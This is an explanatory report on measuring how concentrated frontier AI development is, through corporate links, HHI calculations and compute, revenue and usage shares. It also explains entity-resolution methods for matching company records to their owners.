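# Measuring how concentrated frontier AI development is when companies are linked by subsidiaries, stakes, licences and cloud deals

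## Why the number of AI developers depends on what counts as one company

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Few organisations can pay for the computing this takes, and economists and governments want to know how concentrated development is. Every measure of concentration starts from a list of companies and each company's share of something, such as revenue. The list is more contentious in AI than in most industries because the companies own stakes in one another, rent computers to one another and sell one another's models. Two analysts with identical data can therefore disagree about how many companies to count.

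Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is legally one company, Anthropic, PBC. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It also belongs to a corporate group, which consists of all the legal entities controlled by one ultimate parent, but it is not obvious which entity is that parent. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders set up casts 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, while a separate trust elects the majority of the board. The founders' company received its special voting share as part of the stock market listing that Anthropic completed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

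Amazon and Google both own stock in Anthropic, sell it cloud computing, resell Claude and sell models that compete with it. When trading began, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

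Whether that counts as one independent developer depends on the measure. Judged by votes, it does, at least with respect to Amazon and Google. But two competitors hold claims on more than a quarter of its value, and the chips it uses are in those competitors' data centres.

### Four kinds of link

A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by holding most of its votes. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, its in-house research group, to form Google DeepMind (Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). Until the merger, the two labs counted as two developers by name but one by owner. One name can also cover several legal entities. OpenAI began as a non-profit and founded a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing.

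A minority investment is a holding of less than half of a company's shares, and what it gives the investor varies widely. According to US antitrust agencies in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, such a stake can bring the right to appoint board members or attend board meetings, influence over fundraising and operations, and access to competitively sensitive information. Amazon's stock in Anthropic, however, carries no votes. Minority stakes are common in AI. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra tabulated the big-technology investors in nine AI companies. Nvidia had invested in six of them, including OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Merging all companies that share an investor would wrongly count those six as one, but ignoring the stakes altogether also discards information.

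A cloud partnership is a long-term deal in which a cloud company supplies computing to a developer, often with terms on investment, resale or exclusivity. The supplier can have power over the developer without owning any of it. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to strangle OpenAI. Resale also makes revenue figures harder to interpret. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023.

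In a licensing deal, one company pays to use another's technology, and most such deals leave both companies as they were. License-and-hire deals are harder to count because the company that takes the licence also hires the other's key staff, without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". A count of acquisitions based on company registers would not include them, since no company changed owner.

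### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The usual summary of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of the first firm in percent, and n is the number of firms. A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

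The HHI is easier to understand when converted into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. A market with an HHI of 2,500, for example, is as concentrated as one with four equal-sized firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation to a 1969 work by Adelman.

The common thresholds for market concentration come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. *Guideline 1* classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800, and treats an increase of more than 100 points as significant. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption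 with evidence.

These thresholds are conventions that the agencies have changed over time. The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023, so a market that scores 2,000 is highly concentrated today but would not have been in 2015. The FTC's new head kept the 2023 guidelines after the change of administration in 2025, according to Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025), and they still shape merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

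### What a wrong link does to the score

Imagine a market with five firms, each with 20% of sales. The table gives the score for three versions of the list.

| Firms on the list | Calculation | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five separate firms | 5 × 20² | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Two of the five have one owner | 40² + 3 × 20² | 2,800 | 3.6 |
| One of the five appears as two halves | 4 × 20² + 2 × 10² | 1,800 | 5.6 |

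An analyst who does not know that two of the five firms have the same owner will understate concentration, reporting a score of 2,000 when the correct one is 2,800. If all five are independent but the analyst mistakes a cloud contract for ownership, the analyst will overstate concentration, reporting 2,800 instead of 2,000.

The third row shows a clerical error in which one company appears under two names, perhaps a parent and a subsidiary, with half its sales listed under each. This lowers the score by 200 points to exactly 1,800. The agencies label a market "highly concentrated" only if its score is above 1,800, so this market no longer qualifies.

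A link between two firms matters more when both are large. Counting firms with shares of a% and b% as one company raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 2ab points, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. Missing a link between two firms with 20% each therefore understates the index by 800 points, eight times the rise that US antitrust agencies consider significant in a merger. If the firms have 20% and 1%, the error is only 40 points. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on links among the largest firms.

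In AI, the leading companies are the ones with links that are hard to classify. Korinek and Vipra reproduce market shares for generative AI at the end of 2023 that gave OpenAI's own products 39% and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, 30%. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if counted as two companies and 4,761 if counted as one. The market is highly concentrated either way, but it is equivalent to at most about four equal firms in the first case and about two in the second. Neither treatment is obviously right, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but did not own it. The modified HHI, which adds terms for partial ownership, is one compromise between ignoring a stake and counting it as a merger.

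### Why anyone measures this

The traditional reason to worry about concentration is its effect on prices and entry. Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) lists the standard harms of monopoly, restricted supply and higher prices, and adds the risk that established developers price below cost to keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek were also concerned that if much of an economy runs on one or two models, a fault in one would show up across the economy at once.

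Political power is another reason. Akimitsu cites an argument by Zingales that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, since it can help protect the firm's market position. Korinek and Vipra think the stakes would be much higher if developers built systems that could do any cognitive work a person can. They argue that concentration in that market would probably give whoever controlled the systems unprecedented power, well beyond the economy.

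A regulator who wants to inspect the developers of the most capable models also has to know how many there are and who controls each one. A high concentration score could be bad for customers but good for safety. Vipra and Korinek point out that competition can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that a developer with few rivals has more reason to consider the risks of its own models.

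These purposes call for different lists of companies. An analysis of prices depends on who sets a model's price and whether that party gains when a rival does well, so a large non-voting stake could count. Such a stake counts for much less when a regulator assigns duties, because the regulator needs a company that can change how a model is trained.

### Why AI development may tend towards few firms

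Korinek and Vipra's argument concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Training is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers the developer gets. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Answering one more question costs very little. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one more unit and q the number of units sold, the average cost is F/q + c. This falls as q grows, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Using one model for several tasks, such as checking code and planning holidays, also costs less than using a separate model for each.

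Fixed costs have also risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over about fifteen years. As fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. In an invented example, customers pay $60 billion a year above running costs, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, so six developers can break even. If that spending then triples while the market only doubles, four can break even. The argument depends heavily on whether fixed costs or the market will grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know.

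Unlike in ordinary software markets, a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next model, so its lead may widen by itself. But network effects, which helped a few companies take over social media, are much weaker here, because one person's chatbot does not get much better when a neighbour signs up.

The rising costs also seem to have contributed to the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals. If Korinek and Vipra are right about that, rising costs both reduce the number of developers and create the links between companies that make developers hard to count.

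When Korinek and Vipra published in November 2024, the evidence of actual concentration was weaker than the theory predicting it. GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier, but sixteen labs had since passed its original version. In blind comparisons, the top-ranked model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Korinek and Vipra themselves called the competition fierce. More recent evidence is mixed, since published indices for AI vary widely depending on what they count, but in Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, every provider had less than a fifth of usage on one popular routing platform. Eventual concentration remains a reasonable forecast based on the cost structure.

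### Concentration is not proof of market power

The HHI measures concentration, not market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the level that competition would allow. Akimitsu cites Berry and colleagues, who object to inferring market power from concentration without studying the industry, and Shapiro, who points out that a firm can gain share by being more efficient, which raises the HHI while customers benefit.

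Early generative AI fits that warning fairly well. OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of the market at the end of 2023, counting Microsoft's products. Yet less than twenty months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92%, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. A monopolist secure in its position would not behave this way, although a company trying to drive out rivals might for a while.

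Even when the concentration score is low, developers with separate owners can all depend on one supplier. Akimitsu puts the HHI for advanced chip packaging, which current AI chips require, at 8,100 because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of it.

How the market is defined matters as much as which firms are counted. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Benkard and colleagues found that the median concentration index for narrowly defined products fell between 1994 and 2019. An AI developer with a small share of consumer chatbots may have a large share of coding tools, so the share used to measure concentration depends on the market chosen, even before ownership is considered.

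## Choosing what to count: models, usage, revenue or compute

A developer's share of the industry can mean its share of models released, work that customers send to models, revenue, or the computing capacity that companies own or use. The choice greatly affects how concentrated the industry appears. Counting models released in 2025, Akimitsu puts the HHI for frontier developers near 490, equivalent to a market of about twenty equal firms. Counting the computing capacity that the five largest US developers use gives about 2,220, equivalent to between four and five equal firms.

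### Models released

Akimitsu's figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI's database of notable and frontier models. Each model counts once, for the organisation that produced it, and the 2025 sample has 164 models. The method needs no confidential data and shows roughly how many organisations can build such a model. But it gives a model with a billion users the same weight as one that nobody uses, and a developer can raise its share just by releasing models more often.

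Grouping the same models by country gives a very different score. Akimitsu's count puts it at about 2,977 for 2023 and about 5,539 for 2026, though the 2026 figure is shaky because it covers only 23 models released through July. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which implies a score between 4,040 and 4,150, still very concentrated. A score by country is a poor measure of competition, because Chinese developers compete with one another as well as with American ones. It is more useful for judging how much leverage the Chinese and American governments have.

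Counting business relationships has a similar weakness to counting models, because a trial purchase and a ten-year contract each count as one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) built a network of AI companies and their suppliers, starting from 36 model providers. The HHI for the 740 organisations in computing and hardware was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual scale. Weighting by revenue would probably give a higher score, according to the paper. Chip packaging, one step within computing and hardware, scores 8,100 in Akimitsu's data.

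### Usage

Akimitsu measured usage with data from OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%, giving an HHI of 1,149.

That score depends on how one treats the small providers that appear only as a combined remainder. Akimitsu includes the remainder in the total but does not square it, which in effect assumes that it consists of many tiny firms. If the remainder were 10% of usage, it would add nothing to the score under this rule, whereas a single firm of that size would add 100 points. The published figure is therefore a lower bound.

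Akimitsu also attaches one of four confidence tiers to every figure. "Measured" means a primary count or official statistic, "derived" means a calculation from measured parts, and "modeled" means an estimate with stated assumptions. The lowest tier, "proxy", means a substitute known to differ from the real quantity. OpenRouter usage is a proxy for the model market. The label does not indicate how large the difference is.

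The gap is probably large, because OpenRouter's data leave out people who use a chatbot through its own app and companies that buy directly from a developer. A routing service is also most useful to customers who like to switch between models, so its users are likely to use a wider range of models than average. By Akimitsu's figures, Chinese models drew about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026 and American ones 33%, but according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of the difference must come from price, and part because other companies can host open-weight models, whose files anyone may download. Even so, a market share for OpenAI or Anthropic based on OpenRouter alone would be hard to defend.

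Usage data can show differences in concentration between tasks, which a moderate overall score can hide. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculated a separate HHI for each type of application from all of OpenRouter's 2025 traffic, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A few commercial providers dominated some types, including translation, programming, and legal and health-related work.

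Other usage-type scores differ from Akimitsu's. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) studied the market for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It found that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper classes the latest score as "moderately concentrated", but it seems to use the US threshold from before 2023. The market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold. The latest score is also nearly double Akimitsu's from a few months later, and I doubt that a sudden burst of competition explains the difference.

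For open-weight models, researchers can count downloads from Hugging Face, the main site that hosts them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calculated an HHI this way and found that many downloads came from outdated automatic software that repeatedly fetches the same models without using them. Researchers also have to decide which company to credit when a user downloads one company's adaptation of another's model.

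### Revenue

Revenue is the usual basis for market shares because it weights each sale by what the customer paid, but for AI it is the measure with the worst public data. Some of the best-known estimates come from investors in developers, such as Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Menlo ranks Anthropic first in sales to businesses, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) accepts that order but does not take Menlo's percentages at face value.

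Figures from Epoch, which does not sell models, allow a rough calculation. If China's six leading firms together earn 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, those two have about 91% of the eight companies' revenue. Even if they split it equally, the HHI for the eight is at least 4,130. That is far above 1,149, but it is not an estimate for the whole market because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

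Each company's share is lower when the total covers more of the industry. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion in May, which would be about a quarter of that total. Cloud resale makes such comparisons less reliable, because Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI books only the part it receives.

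Revenue also understates developers that do not charge for most of what their models do. Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements and posts, and both credit it with some of their recent advertising growth, but that growth does not count as model revenue. Revenue can also miss a young developer almost entirely. Every dedicated developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025, including xAI, which by then had about half as much computing capacity as Anthropic.

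Akimitsu's score of 1,410 for cloud computing is also based on revenue. It uses 2025 figures from Synergy Research Group, in which the three largest providers have 63% of the market. The figures cover all cloud services, so they are only a proxy for who has the AI chips.

### Compute owned

Epoch AI's owners series estimates who has the chips. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

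Epoch AI starts with total chip sales, which it estimates mainly from the chipmakers' revenue. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's to a single category for Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely names its buyers, though it does report that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

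The largest buyers also get a discount, so their share of Nvidia's chips is higher than their share of its revenue. If they account for a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, one multiplies their chip count by

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, this adds 3% to 6%.

According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (the companies with the largest fleets of data centres) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter item put their share at about two-thirds. A correction of 15 April 2026 explains most of the difference. Epoch AI (2026) had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A 71% share of the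 corrected total of 20 million is 14.2 million, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million.

Two weeks later Epoch added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled to China, between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This should leave the 71% roughly unchanged, because Epoch assumes that the chips did not come from the hyperscalers' purchases. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure of 72%, but that is the share of AI compute sold since 2022 that ended up in the United States, whoever owns it.

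Epoch AI's figures imply a minimum HHI for chip owners, although Epoch does not give an HHI itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 25% of the world total, which leaves 46% for the other four large owners. The HHI would be lowest if those four held equal shares, at about 1,150 before adding the smaller owners.

The rules for attributing chips affect the result more than the arithmetic does. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company and, for simplicity, assigns jointly owned data centres to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so they account for little of the total. The series shows who could supply or refuse computing capacity, but gives almost no information about which developers are using it.

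H100-equivalents are also only approximate. Epoch AI considers them most accurate for training, while inference depends more on memory and on the speed of connections between chips. Capacity grew 4.6 times in a year on Epoch's index designed for inference, compared with 2.6 times when measured in 8-bit operations. Using the inference index could also change companies' shares if some own chips better suited to inference.

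### Compute used

In September 2026 Epoch launched a second series, which covers the compute that developers use for research, training and inference, whether they own or rent it. The medians and 90% intervals for December 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column gives each developer's share of the five developers' total.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
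| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Squaring the unrounded shares and adding them gives an HHI of about 2,220.

The evidence behind the five rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that to a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending came to 1.64 million chips, which is close to the first figure and lends it some support.

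Anthropic's number is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch allowed for a wide error and multiplied that capacity by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a lower rate than OpenAI's because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's less power-efficient chips. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

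For Google DeepMind, Epoch began with Google's fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents and estimated that 3.4 million were running. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Epoch acknowledges that those two percentages are mostly judgement. Its estimate for Meta has the same problem, because Epoch had to guess how much of Meta's fleet is used to recommend posts and advertisements.

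The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain, because SpaceX has disclosed a lot about its data centres near Memphis. But Epoch's documentation now gives 635,000 instead of 615,000, apparently in case a new group of chips came online before the end of the year. The change moves the HHI by less than ten points.

DeepMind's compute is the biggest uncertainty in the table, but varying it across its whole interval, with the others at their medians, keeps the HHI between about 2,200 and 2,450. The ranking is much less certain than the HHI, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

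More importantly, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers so far, although Epoch also regards the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers. The figures are also a year old. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's share is therefore probably higher now.

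### The denominator

An HHI of 2,220 is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but the HHI for any five firms would be too, because the lowest possible value is 2,000. Most of the result therefore comes from the decision to include only five firms.

The alternative is to measure each developer against all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. The table applies Akimitsu's rule for remainders, which includes everyone outside the five in the total but does not square their share.

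| Denominator | H100-equivalents | Combined share of the five | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five developers only | 6.1 million | 100% | 2,220 |
| World, six-month delay | 12 million | 51% | 580 |
| World, three-month delay | 16 million | 38% | 330 |
| World, all chips sold | 20 million | 31% | 210 |

The 51% is probably a little too high, because the table keeps the medians for Google and Meta fixed, while a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running there. Epoch itself concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute.

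The low scores do not depend much on how the remainder is treated. With 16 million as the denominator, the HHI would still be only about 560 if the remainder were divided among users each as large as SpaceXAI.

Neither denominator matches the market for frontier models. The world total includes chips used to recommend videos, generate images or run biology models, and a customer looking for a coding assistant cannot switch to those services. The total for the five leaves out every Chinese developer, along with Mistral and the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon. Adding small developers with a combined 680,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI has, would bring the score below 1,800. Chinese companies owned about a million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Whether frontier development counts as highly concentrated by compute could therefore depend on a handful of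 developers that Epoch has not yet estimated.

### Matching the measure to the question

Revenue is the best measure for questions about prices, if the market is defined narrowly enough that customers can switch between the products in it. When revenue data are missing, usage data can replace them, preferably from more than one platform.

Usage is a better measure than revenue of the risk that one faulty model disrupts many businesses at once, because a cheap model can be widely used and still earn little. The measure should then be each model's share of usage rather than each company's, because two companies whose products run on the same model would fail together.

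Compute used, ideally excluding the part that serves customers, is the most relevant measure of who could build the next frontier model. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, and a developer with fewer customers could use a larger share of its chips for this. The number of models released is a cruder measure, but it includes capable developers with little compute, such as the Chinese labs missing from Epoch's users series.

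Compute ownership is a measure of dependence because it shows which companies could cut a developer off or raise its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of compute but own almost none of it, so a regulator would have to look at both owners and users to capture these two developers, which are among the most important, and their suppliers.

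## Matching names and records to companies

To calculate a company's share, an analyst has to know which records belong to it. Google can appear in a dataset as Google LLC, Alphabet, DeepMind, Google DeepMind or Gemini, which is a product. Entity resolution means deciding which names and records refer to the same organisation. The two errors are a false merge, which treats two organisations as one, and a false split, which treats one organisation as two.

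Matching records to companies requires recognising different spellings of one legal entity, such as "Mistral AI" and "MISTRAL AI SAS", and linking separate legal entities through ownership. DeepMind and Alphabet, for example, belong together only because Alphabet owns DeepMind. Gupta (2026) points out in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* that often neither record contains evidence of a shared owner. Methods that recognise spelling variants almost perfectly can therefore miss nearly all of the ownership links.

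### The procedure

1. **Clean the names.** Convert them to one case, strip the punctuation and remove legal forms such as "Inc." and "PBC". It is possible to remove too much. Without "AI", Mistral AI has the same name as every other company called Mistral.
2. **Group likely candidates.** Comparing every record with every other is impractical, since the 114,230 organisations in Gupta's data form 6.5 billion pairs. Analysts compare only records that share something, such as a word, a run of letters or an address. Practitioners call this blocking.
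3. **Score each pair** by how well its fields agree.
4. **Accept or reject each pair**, and send doubtful ones to a person.
5. **Attach each entity to its ultimate parent**, with the date on which the link began.

If record A is accepted as a match for B, and B for C, all three become one company, so one wrong match can merge two whole corporate families. This may have happened in Gupta's test. When the software scored every pair instead of only the grouped candidates, its accuracy on individual pairs improved, but the share of families it reconstructed exactly fell from 16.6% to 14.9%. The test had only 181 families, so the fall could be due to chance.

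The date matters because AI companies often change owners. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A list that gives each company one permanent parent will be wrong for part of any period that includes either purchase.

### Scoring a pair with the match weight

The most widely used scoring method comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). For each field, it needs the probability m that the field agrees when both records describe the same company, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different companies. Agreement on a rare value, such as a website address, is strong evidence that the records match because u is tiny.

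MoJ Analytical Services, a team in the UK's Ministry of Justice, gives the resulting score, or match weight, in this form:

M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

Here λ is the chance that two records picked at random match. When a field disagrees, (1 − m)/(1 − u) replaces m/u. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

Suppose one dataset lists "Mistral AI" in Paris, founded in 2023, and another lists "MISTRAL AI SAS" in Paris, founded in 2024. The probabilities below are invented.

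| Evidence | m | u | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting odds, if 1 random pair in 10,000 matches | | | −13.3 |
| Name agrees after cleaning | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| City agrees | 0.8 | 0.05 | +4.0 |
| Founding year differs | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| **Total so far** | | | **−1.5** |
| Website agrees | 0.8 | 0.0001 | +13.0 |
| **Total with website** | | | **+11.5** |

A weight of −1.5 means odds of about 0.36 to 1, or a 26% chance that the records match. The chance is this low for two companies with the same name in the same city because random pairs almost never match, and the shared name and city only roughly offset that. If both records also give the same website, the chance rises above 99.9%.

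Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. The analyst links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and has a person review the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) explains that this rule is optimal in the sense that it sends the fewest pairs to review for chosen rates of false links and missed links. With cut-offs at −7 and +7, for example, the Mistral pair would go to a reviewer if the websites were missing.

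The formula assumes that fields are independent, given whether the records match. Adding a postcode to the table would count almost the same evidence twice, because a postcode nearly determines the city. The method also needs several fields. *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, the guide to Splink, a free program that uses this model, says the program is not designed for a table with only company names. Many lists of AI deals contain little besides names.

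### Rules compared with language models

The best recent error rates come from sanctions screening, where banks must check whether a customer is on a government list. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources and tested several matchers on samples of them. One matcher, which the data provider OpenSanctions used in production, combines 18 hand-designed comparisons of names, dates and identifiers. The others were language models, which were given both records and asked whether they described the same entity.

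The error rates below follow from the published results.

| Matcher | Different entities wrongly merged | Same entity missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-designed rules | 62% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The first row looks terrible partly because OpenSanctions deliberately set a low cut-off, since missing a sanctioned person has serious consequences and analysts review the false alarms. Someone calculating an HHI without a reviewer would need a much stricter cut-off.

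The headline scores in this test are less informative. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of matching pairs found. The rules scored 91.3% and GPT-4o scored 99.0%, but answering "same" every time would have scored 87.0%, because 77% of the pairs matched. Fewer than a quarter of the pairs compared organisations, and a third were secondary records, such as job titles, that OpenSanctions had merged automatically. The error rates for AI companies could therefore be quite different.

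Smith and colleagues got good results by asking the models to look for contradictions instead of similarities. Missing data did not count as a contradiction, which suits company records because they often have gaps. But the models sometimes treated a trivial discrepancy, such as a date that was off by one, as proof of two entities. They also did poorly at matching names in different alphabets. This matters for Chinese developers, whose names can't always be matched by transliteration. Moonshot AI's Chinese name, for example, means "dark side of the Moon", so converting it sound by sound would not produce its English name. Newer models have since surpassed all of these and probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

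### Ownership links that names do not show

Gupta tested the harder problem of finding owners, using 6.6 million US federal contract records from the 2025 financial year. Suppliers to the US government must report their ultimate parent when they register, which gave Gupta 13,716 subsidiary-parent pairs to look for. After cleaning, the two names were identical in 55% of pairs, shared a distinctive word in another 21.5%, and shared none in the remaining 23.5%.

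| Method | Identical names | Shared word | No shared word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match after cleaning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fuzzy match on runs of three letters | 100% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Language-model similarity score | 100% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

The percentages are the share of true links each method found. The last method uses a small language model to turn each name into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It works better when names are similar, but comparing names cannot reveal that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace.

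A better scoring method would hardly help, because most of these links are lost at the grouping stage. Gupta tried seven ways of proposing candidates, including by sound, by address and by similarity of meaning. Together they proposed only 6.8% of the true links between names that share no word. Addresses helped little because the records had them only for parents that had received a federal contract themselves, and only 5.9% had.

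Many linked companies in AI have unrelated names. DeepSeek's name doesn't resemble that of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and Amazon has registered data centres under the name Vadata. A researcher can match the well-known cases by hand because there are few frontier developers. Links are more likely to be missed in data on chips, land and electricity contracts, where the named buyer may be an unfamiliar subsidiary.

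One could also ask a large language model who owns a company, though Gupta did not test this. It would probably work for a famous subsidiary like DeepMind and less well for an obscure or very recently acquired one.

### Where to find parents

Since names are not enough, analysts need an outside source of ownership. The main ones use different definitions of a parent.

| Source | Companies included | What makes a parent | Updates | Main gaps |
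| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Over two million entities, mostly ones active in financial markets | Consolidating the entity's accounts; no set percentage | At yearly renewal, or sooner if the entity reports a change | Start-ups with no LEI; entities with an accepted reason not to name a parent |
| Exhibit 21 of US annual reports | Subsidiaries of companies that file with the US securities regulator | Control; no set percentage | Yearly | Minor subsidiaries; most private companies; the filer's own owners |
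| Commercial databases, such as Orbis | Hundreds of millions of companies | The user's choice, often over 25% or over 50% | Varies by country | Private companies in countries with closed registers; limits on republishing |
| Beneficial-ownership registers, such as the UK's | Companies registered in one country | A person with over 25% of shares or votes, or another form of control | Within weeks of a change, if the company complies | Companies with no large shareholder; closed or partial registers elsewhere |
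| Wikidata | Whatever volunteers have added | No fixed rule | When a volunteer edits the entry | Recent acquisitions; small and independent organisations |

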